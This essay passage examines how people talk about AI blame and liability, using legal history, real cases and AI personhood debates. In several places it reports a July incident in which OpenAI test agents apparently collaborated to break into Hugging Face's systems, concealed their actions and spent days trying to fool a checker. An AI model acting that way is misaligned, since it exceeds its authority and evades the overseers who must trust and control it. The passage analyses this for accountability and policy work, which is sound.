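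She thinks the incident went more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to an AI takeover. This is her personal judgment, and there is no scale to check it against. She argues that agents putting the same effort into fooling human investigators might have left much less evidence. One reader replied that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, because hiding information could just be a useful step for a system trying very hard to finish its task. Without the word "rogue", the reader still described the system as "trying" and "hiding". Another reader, who evidently had not forgotten the company despite the frightening language about the agents, asked what had stopped OpenAI from testing its models on a machine with no internet connection.

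Rules about AI sometimes depend on what a system does by itself. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* points out that, under its safety policy, OpenAI must halt development of a model with certain critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. One of these capabilities is attacking well-defended systems "without human intervention", and the July attack seemed to meet that description. If writers always made a person the subject of the sentence, it would be hard to say whether OpenAI had reached the limit it set for itself.

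Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with his essay but did not take part in the investigation, told Axios that it is "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without such language. He compared earlier cheating to students looking at an answer sheet, and the incident to a whole class breaking into the teacher's office after school. The comparison conveys the change in scale quickly, but it also likens the agents to children who know they are breaking a rule and enjoy it.

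*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise. It proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence, while people still set its objectives and the conditions in which it runs. It also recommends describing each capacity separately, according to the evidence for it. A writer following this approach could say that the agents in July collaborated and concealed things, because the logs show both, but would leave out that they were giddy.

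### One headline, rewritten

The July Associated Press headline "OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue" shows what is at stake. Here are three other ways to write it.

| Headline | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate AI agents band together to hack Hugging Face | Readers learn at once that many systems acted together for a purpose | OpenAI disappears, and "desperate" claims a feeling that nobody has shown |
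| OpenAI test software accesses Hugging Face systems without permission | It names the company and credits the software with no mind | It sounds like a single faulty program, with no coordination or concealment |
| OpenAI failed to contain AI agents that worked together to hack Hugging Face | It names the company, its failure and what the systems did | It is long, and "failed" is a judgment that the story must support |

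The third headline is the best. It has two subjects, each with its own verb, so readers don't have to choose between a negligent company and a dangerous system. The original has one advantage over all three. It shows that the company was offering an explanation, so it would be the right headline for a story about OpenAI's excuses.

Goedecke thinks the choice of words doesn't affect who is at fault. If a group of overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, he writes, people could blame OpenAI without denying that interns have minds. This is right as a matter of logic and also of law, since employers are usually liable for what employees do in the course of their work. But headline writers can't count on every reader to reason this way. When mock jurors had to reassign the fault they had given to an AI, some moved part of it to the victim or the user.

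### Air Canada's chatbot

The historian Jill Lepore asks in the title of an essay, "Is A.I. Above the Law?" In one sense AI is above the law, because an AI system cannot be sued and owns nothing to pay with. An injured person's main concern is whether someone else has to pay.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's real policy did not allow claims after the journey, and the airline refused to refund him. It argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

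The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this argument "a remarkable submission" and wrote that it amounted to saying the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 he ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, for the chatbot's error.

In this real case, a company tried to disown a machine and failed completely. The ruling settles little law because the sum was tiny, other courts need not follow the tribunal, and the airline had put the chatbot on its own website. Air Canada tried to distance itself from its software by using an ordinary legal category, the agent or representative, and did not claim that the chatbot had a mind.

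Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that legislators may create such distance by accident. A statute in which "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between a program's output and an institution's choice to act on it. The article recommends using verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for systems and keeping "decide" for people and institutions. For example, a law should say that a particular contractor runs a face-matching program that a particular developer trained, not that AI verifies someone's identity. This is good drafting advice whatever one thinks about machine minds. But the article names no company that has escaped liability because of such wording, and it notes that many state laws already specify who must test and monitor these systems.

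### The person nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts focused on the errors of operators and pilots.

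A death in Arizona fits her description closely. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. They did charge Rafaela Vasquez, the employee who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had built a system that depended on a bored person staying alert.

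Elish's idea seriously complicates the claim about escaping blame. In such a case, the company benefits when people see the machine as a mere tool and the nearest human as in charge. Advice to credit actions to "people using systems" could therefore make things worse for people like Vasquez, unless it also makes clear which people had real control.

Some American state bills carry the same risk. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would also declare AI systems "nonsentient" and stop them from marrying, owning property or running companies. It would make the owner or user responsible for harm, while developers would be liable for defects or negligence. Missouri legislators have proposed something similar. Under such a law, a small business whose AI agent deletes a customer's records would normally pay first and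 then have to show that the developer had done something wrong, and the declaration that the agent has no mind would not help the business.

### European rules and American gaps

The European Union's new product liability directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by their defective products. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology is so complex that proving this would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, its EU importer or representative can be liable instead.

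Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, even if it argues that the product went "rogue". Liability does not depend on whether the product has intentions. Like the English deodand, the directive does not require fault, but the money goes to the injured person, and the amount depends on the injury rather than the value of the thing that caused it.

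Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it, and neither could Moffatt, who had lost only money. Manufacturers may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and AI developers will presumably try to use that defence.

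American law allows more losses to stay with the people who suffer them. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. No one can sue the agents. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and could not supervise what followed, and the developer can say that it made a general-purpose tool with many legitimate uses. In their account, the system's actual independence shields the user and the developer, and it would still shield them if everyone used Bender and Inie's vocabulary.

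Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine an AI system much as they would a person. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for reasonable care. Courts would then trace these back to the choices of developers, companies that adapted or deployed the system, and users, and each would pay according to its share. Mukherjee and Chang insist that they are not crediting AI with a mind or proposing to make it a person. They use the intentional stance to find the responsible humans, which is the opposite of what critics fear.

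They cite a Roman precedent. A slave could not be a party to a lawsuit but could manage a fund called a *peculium*. The master owed the full amount of a contract he had ordered the slave to make, but no more than the fund contained if the slave was trading with it on his own initiative. Roman lawyers could therefore make masters pay without pretending that slaves could not act, though the fund limited how much many masters owed.

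Their imagined case may exaggerate the gap, because courts can decide that releasing a system you cannot supervise is itself careless. The July attack would test this. American computer-crime law generally requires someone to have entered a system intentionally or knowingly, and apparently no human did. Hugging Face could still argue that OpenAI was negligent, and that claim would depend on OpenAI's precautions, whatever the agents believed.

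### Dogs and wolves

Two related proposals from Harvard take medieval England as a model. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes the one by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, who sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held to account for them:

- "Pomeranians" are low-risk systems with a clear owner, who pays for their mistakes. One was a New York City chatbot whose output included advice that employers could take a cut of workers' tips.
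- "Pit bulls" are dangerous systems with an owner, such as software that ranks emergency patients. The hospital or manufacturer pays, and regulators watch more closely.
- "Foxes" are low-risk systems that nobody controls, such as a free model that thousands of people have copied and altered. Usually nobody pays, unless the creator was malicious or extremely careless.
- "Wolves" are dangerous and have no identifiable owner, so a victim may find nobody to pay.

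The July attack, which Farrar presents as one version of the wolf problem, looks more like an escaped pit bull by the framework's own test. OpenAI owned the agents and was running them at the time, and an owner who loses control of an animal normally remains liable for it. If "wolf" came to mean any system that had escaped its owner's control, the owners who were worst at controlling their systems would benefit most.

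Seán Boddy and his colleagues develop the comparison in a paper they posted in December. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), they take their title from the Charter of the Forest, which Henry III's government issued in 1217. People who kept dogs in a royal forest had to have three claws cut from one forefoot of each dog, so that it could not chase the king's deer. The owner of an uncut dog paid a three-shilling fine. Wolves had no owner to fine, and people hunted them until none were left in England.

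Boddy and his colleagues propose that agents with owners carry a "digital collar" showing what the agent can do and who is responsible for it. That person or company would pay for any harm the agent caused. A collar would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had attacked it but not who owned it. The collar would have to be hard to remove, since agents have already made an effort to disguise what they were doing.

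An agent with no identifiable owner could become a kind of corporation, and would need assets or insurance before it could use the open internet. The agent or its insurer would then pay for any harm. Boddy and his colleagues expect some ownerless agents to choose this status themselves to get access, and call this "self-domestication".

Compulsory insurance works well enough for cars, and an insured agent is much better for a victim than an anonymous one. But a company with a risky agent would have a good reason to make itself hard to identify. It could let the agent incorporate with a small fund, take the profits another way, and leave victims to share whatever was in the fund. Shipowners and parent companies have long used separate companies to limit their losses this way. The scheme would need a rule that anyone who creates, controls or profits from an incorporated agent must pay when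 its insurance runs out.

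## What writers have concluded from this history

People who write about AI disagree about what to learn from the history of blaming objects. Some conclude that nobody should treat a machine as a culprit or a person. Others reply that people have also denied minds to beings that had them. Still others doubt that cases like blaming a fallen beam can teach us much about software that works by itself for a day.

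### Whether blaming machines protects their makers

The most common argument combines points that several writers make separately:

1. People who blame a machine repeat the mistake of the courts that tried animals and objects, because they punish something that cannot be guilty.
2. While they blame the machine, they pay less attention to the people who built, sold or used it.
3. Only those people can pay for the harm or prevent more of it.
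4. Therefore nobody should blame machines or give them a legal status of their own.

Wilson (2024), in *Governing "Things"*, compares punishing AI with the animal trials and the deodand. He thinks people punished animals and objects out of a desire for revenge, which had more to do with "the psyche of the punisher" than with guilt. One of his examples is the Persian king Xerxes, who ordered his men to whip the Hellespont and throw fetters into it after a storm destroyed his bridge there. Wilson finds the same impulse in a 2021 study by Gabriel Lima and others. Participants wanted to punish AI systems even though they thought the punishment wouldn't work and were unwilling to give AI the property or independence that would make punishment possible.

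Wilson repeats the story that people dressed animals in human clothes for their trials, a story Dubois traced to nineteenth-century writers. More importantly, Wilson objects to revenge because it is irrational, and does not argue that it let owners escape responsibility. Xerxes would be a poor example of revenge shielding people from blame, because Herodotus says he had the sea whipped for destroying his bridge and also beheaded the men in charge of building it.

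In Wilson's modern example, the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies, including the former Weight Watchers, to delete AI models they had trained on improperly obtained data. Wilson thinks this comes fairly close to punishing the AI. But a company that has to delete a model loses what it spent on it, so the order penalises the company, much as forfeiting a cart penalised its owner.

*Just an Artifact* (Bryson and Kime, 2011) argues that people identify too closely with machines because they think of language and reasoning as what makes humans special. People who do this may expect a machine to want power, or may feel obligations towards it. Bryson and Kime think both reactions distract people from the real danger, that those who control the machines will misuse them through carelessness or malice. They suspect that the distraction suits "those profiting from the current status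 quo". Their claim about distraction is plausible, but they did not measure what people paid attention to, and they do not discuss animal trials.

Pope Leo XIV applied the argument to law in a speech to AI experts at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. Noovo Info's *Les agents d'IA sont «des outils, pas des personnes»* (2026) reports that he told them machines are tools, not persons. Marcus (2026) reprints his main points in *Report from the Vatican*. The pope warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people to "confront a faceless entity".

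The law can hold both a thing and its owner responsible, as in Exodus, when an ox gored someone after its owner had ignored a warning. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, go further and argue that a legal status for AI could help victims. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant or impose separately, so a court could hold an AI system liable without anyone giving it a vote or supposing that it is conscious. They work at Google DeepMind, which might have to pay for harm its own systems cause.

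Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, it keeps running, and years later it harms someone, who then has nobody to sue. If the AI had legal status, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software, as courts arrest ships when they can't reach the owners.

This is a good answer to the pope, because the victim of an ownerless system already faces an impersonal entity and would be better off if that entity had a bank account. It is less useful when the system has an owner. Then it matters whether the machine's liability would add to the owner's or replace it.

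Under a rule Wilson quotes from the *Institutes* of the Roman emperor Justinian, if a horse or bull hurt someone, its owner could hand over the animal and owe nothing more. If a bear escaped and then did damage, its former owner owed nothing, because his ownership had ended when it got away. A similar rule for AI would reward developers for losing control of their systems. The Romans evidently saw the problem, since another rule in the same chapter forbade people to keep bears or lions near a public road and made them pay for injuries if they did.

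In 2017 the European Parliament asked the EU's executive to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, reports that hundreds of experts signed a letter opposing the idea and that later EU proposals dropped it. Another option on Parliament's list would have limited the liability of manufacturers who paid into a compensation fund, protecting them whether or not robots were considered persons. The pope's warning is therefore sound when a new legal status releases the maker from liability, but such a status can also leave the maker fully liable.

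Wilson also cites the philosopher John Danaher, who foresaw a different problem that he called a retribution gap. As machines cause more harm, people will want to punish someone, but the machine cannot deserve punishment, and its makers may have done nothing bad enough to deserve it either. An angry public might then punish the nearest available person, which is closer to Elish's moral crumple zone than to a company using its product to avoid blame.

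### Prejudice and the impartial machine

Other writers are more worried about bigotry than about lawsuits. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and newspapers describe AI systems as minds that see, judge and decide.
2. This makes the prejudices of the people who built or used a system look like impartial judgment.
3. It also encourages people to rank human beings against machines, or to compare some of them with machines.
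4. Therefore talk of machine minds harms groups that others already look down on.

In November 2022 police in Georgia stopped Randal Quran Reid, a young Black man, as he drove into Atlanta, and arrested him for two thefts in New Orleans, though he had never been to Louisiana. He spent six days in jail while his family paid thousands of dollars to lawyers in two states. Malik (2023), in *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, says the warrants were based solely on a false match by face-recognition software, though the police attributed the identification to "a credible source". Malik blames a series of people, from those who trained the software to the officers who ignored Reid's protests. He borrows the technologist Rumman Chowdhury's term "moral outsourcing" for the habit of blaming machines for human decisions.

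The police in this case, though, never mentioned the software, let alone blamed it. They described its output in words that suited a human witness. If they had written that a program matched two photographs, a judge could have asked how often the program was wrong. This is good evidence that treating a program like a person can help officials avoid awkward questions.

Reid's case is weaker evidence about prejudice. Malik noted that everyone American police had arrested after a false facial recognition match was Black, and that the software identifies people of colour less accurately. Changing how people talk about the software would not make it more accurate. Malik also thought AI was much less capable than its makers claimed. That view looks less plausible now, but his point about Reid does not depend on it.

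Williams (2022), in *Belief, Values, Bias, and Agency*, argues that companies deliberately use hype to obscure what their AI systems do and who made them, which makes it harder for the people they harm to resist. He traces the problem to white supremacist and colonial myths about whose lives count as "truly human", and finds the same myths behind eugenics.

But Williams does not want people to stop imagining nonhuman minds. He compares the wish to build AI with old stories about angels and djinn, and thinks the beliefs of marginalised people could help others relate to such minds without trying to dominate them.

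Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, gives an example in which the comparison may insult people. In 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, likened language models to Deafblind people. He cited the writings of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a baby, to argue that people don't need any particular sense to form concepts. Bender replies that he could not show that language models have inner lives or relationships, and so ended up comparing disabled people, because of their disability, to something that is plainly not human. She found the same argument in a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026.

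The comparison between Keller and the machine hurts because of how deafblind people have been treated, though Agüera y Arcas could say that he meant to raise the machine, not to lower her. In 1765 William Blackstone wrote that English law treated a man born deaf, dumb and blind as an idiot, because he lacked the senses that supply the mind with ideas. Teachers of deafblind people proved this wrong in the next century. Everyone has concepts of things they have never sensed, such as ultraviolet light, and Agüera y Arcas could have used that example instead of comparing a group of people to a product.

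Bender also quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained in 1985 that people who describe machines in human terms tend to describe people in mechanical ones. Kim and McGill's experiments on humanlike AI give his claim some support.

Estrada (2020), in *Human supremacy as posthuman risk*, thinks the danger lies in the view that human interests should always come before others. People who claimed to speak for humanity have usually left much of it out, and he quotes the philosopher Charles Mills's remark that "most persons are non-persons". He mainly criticizes Bryson, whose 2010 paper is titled "Robots should be slaves". Estrada also borrows an example from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. In 1965 *Mechanix Illustrated* promised its readers, "We'll all have personal slaves again", meaning robots. Benjamin pointed out that this "we" did not include the descendants of people freed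 from slavery.

Estrada most fears rules that classify agents by type, because people have often used such classes against one another. The history of the word "fetish" supports him to some extent, since the Europeans who mocked Africans for seeing powers in objects were often bigoted. Psychology also provides a little evidence. In 2019 Lucius Caviola and colleagues reported that people who put human interests far above those of animals were somewhat more likely to hold racist and sexist views. But this is only a correlation, and it concerns animals, not machines.

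Ranking people above software does not require ranking some people above others. Bryson and Kime favour people because an owner can copy and back up a program, whereas a person is unique and irreplaceable. That reason applies equally to every human being. Estrada lists biased face recognition and automated sentencing among the harms of AI, and a policy that put all human beings first would restrict both. His argument is most useful as a warning to check whom a "human-centred" policy protects.

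### Minds that people wrongly denied

People have imagined minds in statues and pictures, but they have also failed to recognise minds that were there. Some writers think that this should make us less confident about machines:

1. People have often been sure that some being could not think or feel, and they were wrong.
2. They relied on tests that suited them, and many of them profited from the result.
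3. Nobody has an agreed test for feeling in AI, and companies would lose money if their products had rights.
4. Therefore we should be as careful about denying minds to machines as about imagining them.

In 1637 René Descartes argued that animals were machines, and he proposed a test. He wrote that someone could build a machine that uttered words, and even cried out when touched in a certain place. But he argued that it could never arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. Because animals fail this test, he concluded that they have no reason at all.

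Descartes was more cautious than some of his followers about whether animals have sensations. The priest Nicolas Malebranche wrote that animals eat without pleasure and cry without pain. Nicolas Fontaine recalled in his memoirs that the admirers of Descartes he had lived among at the abbey of Port-Royal beat dogs with indifference and nailed them to boards to cut them open alive.

Conversation seems to be a poor test of feeling. Language models now pass Descartes's conversation test, at least as he stated it, and dogs still fail it, but hardly anyone concludes that a chatbot feels more than a dog does.

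Doctors made a similar mistake about babies. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because anaesthetics could kill a fragile baby and partly because many surgeons believed that newborns did not really feel pain. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues published a trial with premature babies who needed heart surgery. Those who received a strong painkiller had smaller stress reactions and fewer complications than those who did not.

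Writers on AI more often bring up slavery. *Tool or Colleague?* quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who worried in an early article that refusing to consider rights for AI felt "akin to American slave owners" denying rights to slaves. He eventually rejected the comparison. An essay in the online journal Glass Bead finds the parallel throughout the history of robots. Aristotle described slaves as animated tools. In 1931 the inventor S. M. Kinter posed with "Rastus Robot", also known as "the mechanical negro". More recently David Levy, a chess master and AI expert, argued that society would come to accept marriage between humans and robots as it had accepted marriage between races.

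American slaveholders knew that the people they enslaved could think, so slavery is a poor example of an honest mistake about minds. Several states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, which assumed that they could learn. Officials credited them with minds when they wanted to punish them, and treated them as property the rest of the time. Courts tried enslaved people for murder and theft, and Virginia paid the owner when it hanged one of them.

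Slavery shows how far people will go to ignore a mind they plainly recognise when they profit from doing so. This is relevant when a company assures the public that its product feels nothing. The lesson depends only on comparing the company with the slaveholder. Comparing the software with the enslaved person adds nothing and is demeaning, because it suggests that Black people's humanity was once as open a question as a chatbot's feelings are now. Levy's comparison with interracial marriage has the same fault, because the laws against it kept apart two people who both wanted to marry, whereas nobody knows whether a robot wants anything.

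A Glass Bead essay adds a reason to be suspicious of generosity towards machines. The United States adopted the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868 to protect formerly enslaved people. By the early 1880s a railway company was claiming its protection as an "artificial person", and in 1896 the Supreme Court approved racial segregation despite the amendment. The essay suggests that electronic personhood might be a "moral capitulation", because officials would be giving a biased program legal status when they should be dealing with the causes of its bias.

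The argument about denied minds also relies on a biased sample. A list of minds that people wrongly denied leaves out the things they correctly said had no mind, such as carts and church bells, so we cannot use it to estimate how likely the next denial is to be wrong. There was also good evidence that dogs and babies feel, even when people denied it, since both have nerves like ours and cry when someone hurts them. A language model's description of pain is weaker evidence than a cry, for the same reason that the exclamations in the July logs are.

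Even a small chance that a system can suffer may justify an easy precaution, such as Anthropic's rule against abusing its models. A burdensome or dangerous precaution, such as letting an AI refuse to be switched off, would need much better evidence.

### Beams, pigs and software with goals

A sceptic can doubt that any of these cases tell us much about AI agents:

1. A beam has no goals, and a pig has only simple ones, such as finding food.
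2. An AI agent can pursue a goal through many steps that nobody specified.
3. Courts that treated beams and pigs as wrongdoers were wrong because beams and pigs lack the abilities of a wrongdoer.
4. Therefore their mistake does not show that people are wrong to treat AI agents as agents.

In November 2026 METR reported that the best public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. Most of these were software tasks with checkable answers. In 2011 Bryson and Kime could use the chess computer Deep Blue as an example because it had no representation of power or human society. They also mentioned internet worms, which they said no more intend to outdo other programs than a bomb intends to destroy a city. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to dismiss in this way.

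Dennett's intentional stance helps to explain the difference. It is one of three ways he described of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses physics, for example to work out that a rotten beam will fall. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will do what it was designed to do, and so expects an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven.

Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a thing assumes that it is rational. They work out what it ought to believe, given its information, and what it ought to want, given its situation and purpose. They then predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

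The sceptic is right that the stance is useful only if it predicts more than simpler methods do. It adds nothing for a falling beam. It helps a little with the sow of Savigny, because a hungry pig will look for food, but calling her a murderer does not improve the prediction. It helps a great deal with the agents in July, as Cotra's investigation showed.

*Tool or Colleague?* criticises Dennett for using the idea in two ways. He denied claiming that such systems "really have beliefs and desires", but also wrote that some computers "undeniably are intentional systems". Legal writers have used both versions. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue that the law could treat a program as an intentional agent if doing so best explains and predicts its behaviour. Solum thought that everyday dealings with complex AI might eventually persuade judges to take its claim to rights seriously.

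The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby objects that Dennett overlooked the people involved. A thermostat has a purpose only because someone gave it one. That is true of thermostats, but the July agents spent days trying to fool a checker without being asked.

We can predict a system's behavior very well and still not know whether it deserves blame. When we blame someone, we usually assume that they could have understood why the act was wrong and held back for that reason. Nobody blames a chess computer for taking a rook, however well it plays. The question is harder with an AI agent, which may produce a good explanation of why hacking is wrong and then hack something. To answer it, investigators would have to find out whether such explanations ever change what the agent does.

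Being able to predict a system's behaviour does not settle whether it feels anything either, as Goedecke's example of a chess program showed. The intentional stance works badly on newborn babies because they have few plans to predict, but they still feel pain. Dennett wrote that in extreme cases we might also give up the stance towards people with severe mental illness, but they do not feel any less because their behaviour is hard to predict.

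Dennett would probably have resisted a sharp line between feeling and behaviour, because he thought consciousness consists in what a brain does. But he did not think everything that passes for a person should be treated as one. Before he died in 2024, he warned against "counterfeit digital people" and called for harsh penalties for the companies that make them.

*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (Radanliev, 2026) offers a way to answer the sceptic, with better comparisons than beams and pigs. They include Talos, an artificial guardian in Greek myth, and the golem of Jewish folklore, a clay protector that people could override. In Radanliev's reading, people give an artificial servant limited authority and remain responsible for what it does. He concludes that the danger of AI comes from people giving up that responsibility, not from machines being independent.

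These servants had tasks to carry out, so they resemble AI agents more than a beam does. But they are characters in stories, and Radanliev chose each one because it illustrated a particular feature of delegation, so it is not surprising that he found those features recurring. He also defines moral agency in a way that excludes AI, so his conclusion that only people are responsible follows partly from his definition. He did not need to choose between human failings and machine independence, since both contributed to the attack in July.

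Law supports his main point better than myth does. Roman masters and modern employers have had to answer for people with full human minds, so an AI agent's ability to work alone for a day doesn't excuse its developer. That ability does change the precautions the developer should take. Besides checking for failures, as a builder checks whether a beam might fall, the developer has to consider what the agent might try to do.
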